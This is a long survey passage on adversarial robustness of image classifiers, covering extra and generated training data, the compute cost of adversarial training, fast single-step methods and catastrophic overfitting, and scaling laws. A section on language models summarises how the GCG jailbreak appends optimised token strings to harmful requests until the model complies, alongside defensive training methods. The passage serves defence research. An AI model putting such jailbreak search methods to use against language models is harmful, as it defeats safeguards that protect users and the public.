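Self-training can replace human labelling only if wrongly guessed labels do little damage. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, allows a test of this because its 531,000 extra images already have labels. Carmon and colleagues found that a network trained on the 73,000 core images alone had 75.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels. Guessing the labels therefore lost 0.4 points of the 11.1-point gain that true labels gave. However, house numbers are easy to read, and only 1.6% of the guesses were wrong.

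Uesato and colleagues tested much higher rates of label error on CIFAR-10. They trained robust networks on 4,000 labelled images and 16,000 others whose labels they corrupted. When they replaced labels with random wrong classes, robust accuracy hardly changed until more than 20% were wrong. With half the labels wrong, robust accuracy had fallen by less than 10%, and the network still scored 8.0 points higher than the best one trained without the 16,000 images.

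Random labelling errors are easier to tolerate than those of a real labeller, which may repeatedly confuse the same classes. The team therefore also used classifiers trained on as few as 500 images to produce labels, up to 48% of which were wrong. Robust accuracy stayed nearly flat up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% the extra images still raised it by 6.3 points. Ordinary training was far more sensitive to labelling errors, with clean accuracy falling by about 0.78 points for every percentage point of error.

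Uesato's team explained the difference by arguing that the extra images are needed for stability, the property that a small change to an image leaves the network's answer the same. An adversarially trained network already learns the classes fairly well from the labelled images, but its stability fails to carry over to new images. A picture of a cat with the label "dog" is bad for learning classes, but it can still help train the network to keep its answer constant under small changes.

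A few thousand labels may be enough to train a robust model. Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images with labels and another 32,000 without. Their model reached 54.1% robust accuracy, 1.4 points less than with all the labels. TRADES reached 32.4% using the 4,000 labelled images alone. When the 32,000 unlabelled images came from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.6%. On SVHN, a model trained on 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images came within 1.8 points of one trained with all the labels.

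The 20-step attack used to measure these scores is weak. The MultiTargeted attack lowered the robust accuracy of the team's larger models by a further seven to nine percentage points, so the differences between the networks trained with few labels are more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

In Carmon's version of the test, networks trained with 8,000 labels matched those trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images, and networks trained with 2,000 labels came within about two points. These figures understate the number of labels needed, because the classifier that picked the 500,000 extra images was trained on every CIFAR-10 label. Carmon and colleagues expected that selecting images with fewer labels would make little difference, because self-training had tolerated some irrelevant images well, but they did not test this. Both sets of results date from 2019, and an adaptive attacker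 might do better than the standard attacks used in the tests.

### Images from a generator

Few fields have a large stock of unlabelled but relevant images. CIFAR-10 researchers lost theirs when the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used artificial images instead. Their best generator was a denoising diffusion model (DDPM), which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. It was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The team generated a million images with it, used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels, and trained a robust network on the original and generated images together.

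In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on the 500,000 real photographs, so the results can be compared. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack combined with MultiTargeted. The smaller network has 28 layers and 36 million parameters, and the larger one has 70 layers and is wider.

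| Extra training images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.44% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| 500,000 real | 63.05% | 65.88% |
| 100 million generated, longer training | 63.38% | 66.10% |

Adding half a million real photographs gave scores about 2.3 points higher than adding a million generated ones, at both network sizes. A hundred million generated images closed the gap, but the network that used them also trained five times as long as the one with a million, so the table doesn't separate the effect of more images from that of longer training. The two papers come from largely the same DeepMind team and share the 63.58% result, so neither is an independent check on the other. All these scores are now well below the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench.

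Robust accuracy depended heavily on the choice of generator. Gowal and colleagues tested five sources on the smaller network, using a million images from each. The diffusion model raised robust accuracy to 60.73%, and StyleGAN2, a generator that produces very realistic pictures, raised it to 58.17%. Two older kinds of generator gave 55.99% and 55.51%. The simplest source, which fitted one Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class, produced only blurs but still gave 55.37%. This gain of 0.93 points is small, but ten repeated runs without generated images varied by only about 0.4 points.

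StyleGAN2 scored better than the diffusion model on the usual measure of image quality, so realism alone does not explain the ranking. For each of 10,000 generated images, Gowal and colleagues searched for the most similar picture among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With an ideal generator, a third of the images would have their closest match in each group. The diffusion model came nearest to this, with 29% matching a training image, 29% a test image and 42% another generated image. Images from the older generators mostly matched other generated images. With mixup, 90% matched a training image, which may be why it adds so little. The team cautioned that their measure of similarity is inaccurate.

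They also proved why even blurs can help. For a network with unlimited capacity, three conditions are enough for training on generated images to work as well as training on real ones:

- The labeller is right about every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an unrealistic image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic one and gets a different label.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

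The generated images do not otherwise have to look real. But an actual network has limited capacity and uses some of it on unrealistic images, so a good generator matters more for small networks. In one experiment, the team used pictures from one of the older generators in place of real images and made 99% of the training images blurry. A small network then scored 17.37 points lower than the large one.

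In practice, the labeller doesn't have to be perfect either. When Gowal and colleagues used one with a clean accuracy of only 74.47%, the larger network reached 59.83%. That was 3.75 points lower than with their normal labeller, whose clean accuracy was 95.68%, but higher than without generated images.

Rebuffi and colleagues improved robustness without new images by combining two techniques. The first, CutMix, pastes a patch of one image into another. The second uses a running average of the network's parameters over training instead of their final values. CutMix alone did not raise peak robust accuracy, just as Rice and colleagues had found for cutout and mixup. But it prevented robust overfitting, which made the averaging more effective. Together the two techniques raised the larger network's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07% with only the original photographs. Adding a million generated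 images raised it to 64.20%, and adding the 500,000 real images instead raised it to 66.56%.

Generated images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57.14% to 66.10%, and the generator needed no extra photographs. The whole procedure, including training the generator and the labeller, used only the dataset's 50,000 labelled photographs. The training method, not the dataset, therefore limited the earlier score. The gain presumably comes from assumptions about pictures built into the generator's design and from much more computation.

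Generthe images still takes real data, because the generator learned from the full CIFAR-10 training set. These experiments do not show how well it would work with only a few thousand photographs. Researchers with so few would probably have to borrow a generator trained on other data. Gowal and colleagues did this for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They used a generator trained on the full ImageNet collection, and robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 26.66%. Some of that gain may come from ImageNet photographs that are not in Tiny ImageNet, so here the dependence on data moved to the generator.

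On ImageNet, where the generator had no outside photographs to learn from, robust accuracy rose by only 0.86 points. Generated images may add less when the original dataset is already large, but this experiment also used a different network and larger images.

### Models trained on web-scale data

The largest image models learn from billions of pictures, far more than anyone has used for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 pretrained models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some models had learned from labelled images, some from images alone (self-supervised learning), and some by matching images with captions (contrastive learning).

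Unlike the attacks in the CIFAR-10 experiments, these used no gradients and had no perturbation budget. Two of the six categories laid coloured geometric patterns over the picture, and a third added objects from other photographs. The other three were random perturbations, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. These changes are easy to see but leave the content recognisable. Six people who viewed pictures overlaid with one of the geometric patterns named the object correctly more than 93% of the time, even at the heaviest setting.

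A model that does well on this test could still fail completely under PGD, because none of these attacks searches for a particular model's weaknesses as PGD does. Carmon's ordinary self-training showed that extra data alone does not prevent this.

On average, models with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. For models with ten times as many parameters, the difference was 13.4 points. Neither difference can be attributed to data or size alone, because models with more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59). For some attacks, Zimmerli and colleagues had no matching unaltered pictures and estimated the success rate from similar ones. When they checked this method on attacks with known results, its estimates were about 3.1 points too low on average. This error is about as large as the difference associated with ten times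 as much data, but it was similar enough across models to leave their ranking mostly unchanged.

Image quality seemed to matter at least as much as quantity. The largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP, a contrastive model trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, came close. Most versions of CLIP, another contrastive model, did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspected that the captions and images collected from the web were of poor quality.

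The effect of the training objective is less clear. The paper's abstract lists it among the factors that matter more than scale, but the summary of contributions calls the objective's influence minimal compared with data selection and model size. The average attack success rate was 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for models trained on labels. But the last group includes older and smaller networks such as ResNet50, which could explain the difference.

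Comparing ready-made models like DINOv2 and CLIP cannot settle these questions, because the models differ in images, objective, architecture and size, and any of these could explain the gap between them. The study's closest approach to a controlled comparison is between CLIP models of identical architecture. Those trained on more data were almost always more robust, but their datasets may also have differed in quality. Isolating the effect of data selection would require training the same network several times on equally large collections of different quality. Carmon and colleagues did this on a small scale by mixing random pictures into their set of 500,000, and robust accuracy rose with the share of relevant images. Repeating the experiment with billions of images would take far more computation, especially with adversarial training.

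## What adversarial training costs and what cheaper training loses

The cost of adversarial training depends on the number of attack steps and on what each pass through the network has to calculate.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step runs a batch forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward through the layers to get the gradients. At each layer, the backward pass calculates how the loss depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's input. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so an ordinary step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone.

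An attack doesn't change the weights, so its backward pass needs only the gradient for the input. Each PGD step therefore takes two units of compute, and ten steps take 20. Updating the weights on the attacked images takes another three units, the same as an ordinary training step. The total is 23 units, or about 7.7 times an ordinary step.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculated a factor of nine for the same number of attack steps. The difference comes from their use of TRADES, which compares the network's answers on clean and attacked images:

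- The ten attack steps cost 20 units.
- A forward pass on the clean images costs one, because the attack needs those outputs for comparison.
- Two more forward passes, on the clean and the attacked images, give the loss and cost two.
- The backward pass covers both sets of images and costs four.

That makes 27 units against three. Reusing the first clean output would save one of them.

Counting every attack step as a full training step gives a higher figure. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) count this way in *Adversarial Training for Free!* and estimate that ten-step training takes 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their timings on CIFAR-100 fall between the two counts. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, two-step training 2,053 minutes (2.5 times as long) and seven-step training 5,157 minutes (6.4 times as long). Counting full steps gives factors of 3 and 8, and the count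 that assigns less computation to backward passes gives 2.3 and 5.7.

On large datasets, these factors once made robust training impractical for most research groups. Shafahi and colleagues describe an ImageNet model that another team trained on 128 GPUs against 30-step attacks, using about 31 times the computation of ordinary training. More hardware alone is unlikely to be enough, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance on CIFAR-10.

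### Using each gradient twice

The backward pass of an ordinary training step already calculates nearly everything needed for the gradient with respect to the image. "Free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses that gradient for the attack instead of throwing it away:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation, which is zero at the start of training.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and for the images.
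3. Update the weights with the first gradient. Move the perturbation by the full budget in the direction of the second gradient's signs, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has had m rounds, then go on to the next batch and keep the perturbation as its starting point.

To keep the total amount of computation the same, the method makes only 1/m as many passes through the dataset. Each perturbation comes from the weights as they were before the latest update, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

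On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes and reached 46.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 against a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. A model of the same design trained with seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.5%. Ordinary training took 780 minutes. More repetition lowered clean accuracy, from 91.5% with m = 2 to 83.9% with m = 10, because the network sees each image on fewer separate occasions.

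Free training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took just over two days on four P100 GPUs. It gave 43.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 31.8% at 4/255. Two-step PGD training reached 36.3% at 4/255 but took about 3.5 times as long. Free training of a much deeper network, ResNet-152, nearly closed this gap with 36.0%, but it took about 2.4 times as long as training the ResNet-50, which removed most of the time saving.

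### One step from a random start

The fast gradient sign method needs only one attack step, but networks trained on it had usually failed against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made the method work by changing where the step starts. They shift every colour value by a random amount within the budget ε, take one step of size 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's signs, clip the result to the budget and update the weights. By their count, one pass through the data takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes.

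They also borrowed two techniques from a competition in fast training. The first is a learning rate that rises from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, which cuts the number of passes through the data from hundreds to tens. The second is 16-bit arithmetic, which newer GPUs process faster. With both techniques, a single consumer graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes.

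Most of that speed came from changes other than the single-step attack. Seven-step PGD training with the same techniques reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, while the original code of Mądry and colleagues, which used a different network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. The single step made training about 2.8 times faster than comparable PGD training.

The drawbacks of training with the attack that needs less compute appear in longer runs. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for the same 18-layer network, with the speed-ups applied to every method. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

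| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Single step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Free training, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training can be as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues originally reported for PGD training, but PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 points higher than single-step training.

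A network trained with a weak attack might seem robust only because the test attack fails to find the changes that would make it misclassify images. Wong's team checked for this on handwritten digits with an exact method that searches every permitted change. For changes of up to 0.1, it verified 96.8% of test images as robust for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. The method is too slow for networks trained on larger images, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results come only from attacks.

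On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, while free training took 52 hours. Single-step training matched free training's robust accuracy at 2/255, but its clean accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 64.4% for free training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail without warning, a problem Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero within about one epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy against the single-step attack stays high or rises. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually over many epochs and never falls to zero.

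*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without a random start. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so monitoring only the single-step attack would have hidden the collapse.

If the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region, the single-step attack reaches the worst permitted image by taking one full step in the direction of the gradient's signs. If the loss curves, the step can overshoot. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at the original image, rises to 3 at a distance of 4/255 in this direction, and falls to 0.2 at 8/255. A single step of 8/255 skips the image at 4/255, so the network never trains on it. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches that image after two steps. Training only on the endpoints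 therefore allows the network to lower its training loss by bending the loss surface, which is a form of gradient masking.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random change within the budget, and the cosine compares the directions of the gradients at the original image and at the changed one. The cosine is 1 if the gradient is constant in the region and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. It dropped sharply when training collapsed. Depth is not the cause, since the collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the loss nonlinear enough to cause it.

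Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by giving the network more varied examples, because a single step from the original image always moves each value by the full budget or not at all. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with ten-step PGD training that forced every value to end at the full budget, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not essential.

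They argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. For step size α and d input values, the average Euclidean length of the change is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With the recommended α of 1.25ε, this is about 0.89ε√d. At a budget of 8/255, that is the length of a plain single step of about 7/255. Training with that step and no randomness gave a robust accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a plain step of 8/255. All three runs used early stopping.

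*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that a random start lets the network recover after it begins to overfit. In its experiments, single-step training without a random start stayed robust if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. Both explanations could be true, because shorter changes could make a collapse less likely and recovery could undo any that still occur.

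Neither mechanism makes the random start safe for long training or large perturbation budgets. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from the 20th epoch to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. With early stopping, single-step training recovered some robust accuracy, reaching 22.2% at 16/255, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

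Detecting a collapse takes little computation. Wong and colleagues measured accuracy against five-step PGD on one batch of training images, a check they could repeat after every epoch, and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign to prevent the collapse altogether. It adds gradient alignment to the training objective so that the loss stays nearly linear within the budget. Single-step training then worked at larger budgets and came close to ten-step PGD training. The extra term requires differentiating a gradient, which uses up some of the computation that single-step training saves.

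Later methods mostly change the starting point or the length of the step. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes one that learns a starting point for each image and another that reuses information from earlier epochs. A third, N-FGSM, removes the clipping and makes the changes larger. Its success casts doubt on the idea that random starts work simply by shortening the change. According to the same paper, existing remedies still don't adequately explain the collapse. New methods are still routinely judged on whether they avoid catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a fast training method based on second-order attacks, keeps plain single-step training as a baseline for judging whether other methods overcome the problem.

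### Training language models on perturbed embeddings

The attack takes up a much larger share of the training computation for language models, because text cannot be changed by a small amount. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can only swap one token for another. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising swaps, but each swap is a large jump, so the gradient's estimate of its effect is often wrong and the attacker has to test many candidates.

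The best-known search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps adjusting the string until the model complies. In its standard setting, each step calculates one gradient and runs the model on 512 candidate strings. That takes about 514 forward passes per step, or 257,000 for a full 500-step search on one request.

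Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation in *HarmBench* with a training method called R2D2. It keeps a pool of partly optimised strings and improves them by five GCG steps at a time instead of starting each search from scratch. Five steps still take about 2,570 forward passes for each request.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoided the search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* by attacking embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts tokens before its first layer. These numbers can change gradually, so the attack can follow the gradient as PGD does on images. Ten steps take about 20 forward passes, less than a hundredth of the number needed for the five GCG steps.

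One of their methods trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the altered embeddings, and adds ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model remains useful. Another trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not need the ordinary conversations. They tested five models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Both methods made the models substantially more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, three attacks that use real text.

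Experiments support this transfer, but nothing guarantees it. An altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any actual token, and a real jailbreak may change the embeddings by far more than the training attack did. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier defences failed on more than 50% of harmful requests, counting a request as a failure if any one of several attacks succeeded on it. The paper's own method, which combines text attacks with embedding attacks during training, failed on fewer than 20% and took about as long to train as embedding methods.

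### Robustness Tokens

Another approach takes even less computation: it freezes all of the model's weights and trains only a small addition to its input. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) applies this to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and convert each patch into a token. The method adds ten learned tokens to the sequence and keeps them secret. Training adjusts these tokens so that the model's internal descriptions of a clean image and an attacked version of it both move towards the original model's description of the clean image.

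Training the tokens for DINOv2 models took only about 200 steps on batches of eight images, or 1,600 images in all. Each step required a 30-step attack and one update of the tokens, for a total of about 6,200 gradient calculations. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by about half a percentage point on average.

The reported gains are large. Under PGD, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 31.9% for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 0.3% to 63.1% for the largest. Results under AutoAttack were similar, with the second-largest model's accuracy rising from 1.8% to 60.1%.

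However, Pulfer and colleagues computed all these attacks on the original model, without the tokens that the defended system contains. The test is therefore closer to a black-box attack through a substitute model, although they call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the original model completely. Attacks through a substitute can be far weaker than white-box ones, as Mądry and colleagues found with their CIFAR-10 classifier.

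The PGD attack was also weaker than its stated budget of 8/255 would allow. The team required a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels, which limits the root-mean-square change to 2.55 brightness steps. Shifting every value by the full eight steps would give a ratio of only about 30 decibels.

An adaptive attacker would include the tokens in the gradient calculation, or train substitutes if the real ones stayed secret. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that substitutes could be easy to make because the tokens train quickly. They suggest varying the number of tokens and the layers that receive them, but leave open how well an attacker could infer these choices. Until someone runs such an attack, the results support only the claim that the tokens block attacks computed without them.

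### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust training also lowers clean accuracy, but most papers don't report an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* supplies this comparison for the models on RobustBench by subtracting an ordinary model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy. The ordinary models used include the best published model, the median published model, the best one available in the year the robust model appeared, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

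The average shortfall, shown in the table in percentage points, depends heavily on which models are compared. The last column includes only robust models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Shortfall against the best ordinary model | Shortfall at the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
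| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The comparison with the best ordinary model is useful for choosing a system to deploy, but part of that gap comes from better architectures and larger training sets. The last column is a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Ordinary networks of these designs typically reach about 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the 7.9-point loss at 8/255 roughly triples the number of errors.

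For 94 models, Bunzel had no exact match and used a related architecture instead. These stand-ins look unreliable on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which *VanillaBench* lists as 20.21 points below its stand-in. This implies that the stand-in scores 95.34%, exactly the figure Bunzel gives for it on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the shortfall about 5.6 points. The exact matches avoid this problem, but ten models are few for an average.

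Even exact matches do not perfectly isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of training the networks, so the training recipes differ. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 also used additional data. If their ordinary counterparts did not, the measured loss of accuracy is too small.

The loss has shrunk on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Newer architectures probably account for part of the rise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MixedNUTS comes closest of the robust entries to the best ordinary model, with clean accuracy 4.3 points lower. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so the defender has to run both.

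*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on attacked images, and combines them into one network by keeping a running average of their weights. From a certain point in training, it periodically resets both copies to that average, so that they don't drift too far apart for averaging to work. The paper reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods, without a larger final network. The clean copy adds one ordinary training step to each adversarial one, which would raise the computation for plain ten-step training from 23 units to 26.

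## Scaling laws and a human test of the remaining error

Larger networks, more generated images and better generators all raise robust accuracy, but they also take more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the three factors combine and concluded that scale alone could not solve the CIFAR-10 problem, because robust accuracy at 8/255 should level off near 90% however long training continues. They then showed the images that had fooled their best network to people, who also misidentified many of them.

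### A formula for the robust loss

The team trained eight sizes of WideResNet, the usual convolutional network for this benchmark, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from three related generators. The team obtained seven datasets of different quality by running one of the generators for different numbers of steps. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. The datasets' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images, and the network saw nearly all of them only once, so repetition did not obscure how much new images helped.

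The loss on attacked test images closely followed this formula:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. L is the TRADES loss after 40 steps of PGD, so it includes errors on clean images as well as attacked ones. The first term falls as the network grows, but halving it takes about 18 times as many parameters. The second falls as the dataset grows, but halving it takes about 20 times as many images. The third depends only on image quality, so adding parameters or images of the same quality does not reduce it.

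Accuracy under the same attack is a linear function of the loss L: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. For a model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms of the loss are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.56. They sum to 0.75, which gives an accuracy of 69.5%. Ten times as much computation, split evenly between parameters and images, would raise this to about 72.9%. Perfect images would raise it to 73.0% with no extra training.

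Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on their best images and the two quality exponents to three more datasets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses on two held-out datasets. It did not work well for the worst images (FID 35.54), which needed a more complicated formula. They also excluded small networks with very large datasets from the fit, because those networks did worse than the formula predicts. All the generators were closely related, and a different kind might not fit the same curve, as Gowal's results with StyleGAN2 suggest.

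### The record on CIFAR-10

According to the fitted formula, extra computation is best used to increase parameters and images at about the same rate. The previous record network, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack, was too large for the number of images it had learned from. With the same computation, the team trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%.

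The largest network has 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, with one real photograph for every seven generated images. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. For a network of this size, the formula predicts 73.6% under PGD, which usually gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack, so the network did slightly better than predicted. The real photographs may have helped.

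No later model on RobustBench had beaten 73.71% by April 2026. MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, 75.28%, but it uses the same trained network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An adaptive attack lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. MeanSparse's designers also added the operation to an older network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Its score rose to 72.08% under AutoAttack but fell to 68.94% under the adaptive attack. The record may also have lasted because few people still submit models, as Bunzel's count suggests.

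Scale has also helped on ImageNet. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, describe AdvXL, a 2024 framework for very large adversarial training runs. Its best model, with about a billion parameters and about five billion training examples, reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work.

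### Where the operations go

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training run takes 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. The estimate was never more than 1% off in their own runs. With 100 million parameters and 100 million images, a run takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹.

The corresponding rule for ordinary training of language models is 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens. For each weight and token, the forward pass takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes four. The constant for robust image training is about 1,300 times larger, but the attack accounts for only a factor of nine, which would raise the constant from 6 to 54.

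The remaining factor of about 145 comes from convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image and so uses each weight many times. A WideResNet processes a CIFAR-10 image in three stages, on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions. Each stage has about four times as many weights as the one before, so for every weight used 1,024 times in the first stage, there are four used 256 times in the second and sixteen used 64 times in the third. The average is 3,072/21, or about 146 uses per weight, which almost exactly matches the factor. The two rules also count different things, images and tokens, and one image contains far more information than one token.

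### How firm the ceiling is

With perfect images and unlimited scale, only the constant 0.48 remains in the formula, which the straight line converts to 89.8%. With the best images the team had, the ceiling is about 84%. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations to match human performance assumes perfect images. This is about 700 million times the computation of the record run and would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the kind available in 2024. The formula implies a network with a few trillion parameters, trained on tens of trillions of images.

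These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and they depend on the shape of the curve. The more complicated formula, which also covers the worst images, has a loss floor of 0.52, which the same straight line converts to an accuracy ceiling of about 87%. A third method fitted a simple power law with no floor. At 10²⁵ operations, with images of FID 1.76, it predicted a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), whereas the two formulas with a floor predicted 0.61 (about 80%) and 0.63 (about 79%). The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain, because the team fitted the line to networks with much lower accuracy, and at a loss of zero it would give an impossible 126%.

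The exact ceiling is less certain than the slow rise in accuracy, which appears in all the fits. Even in the most optimistic fit, going from 74% to 88% takes thousands of times the computation of the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore recommend work on better training algorithms and architectures instead of larger runs.

### Showing the images to people

A ceiling on robust accuracy below 100% could mean that the training method has a limit, or that some test images no longer match their labels after the attack. The AutoAttack test assumes that an image keeps its label after any change within the perturbation budget. In images as small as CIFAR-10's, a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a horse look like a dog.

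To see how often this happens, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the record network. They chose among the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images, so the alterations had made most of them harder to recognise, though some were already difficult.

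The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest showed no clear object of the labelled class.

The record network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly, or 73.71%. Removing the 727 invalid images raises its accuracy to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). The second row of the table gives an estimate of human accuracy, calculated by adding the average person's correct answers on the remaining images to the network's 7,371.

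| | All images | Without invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

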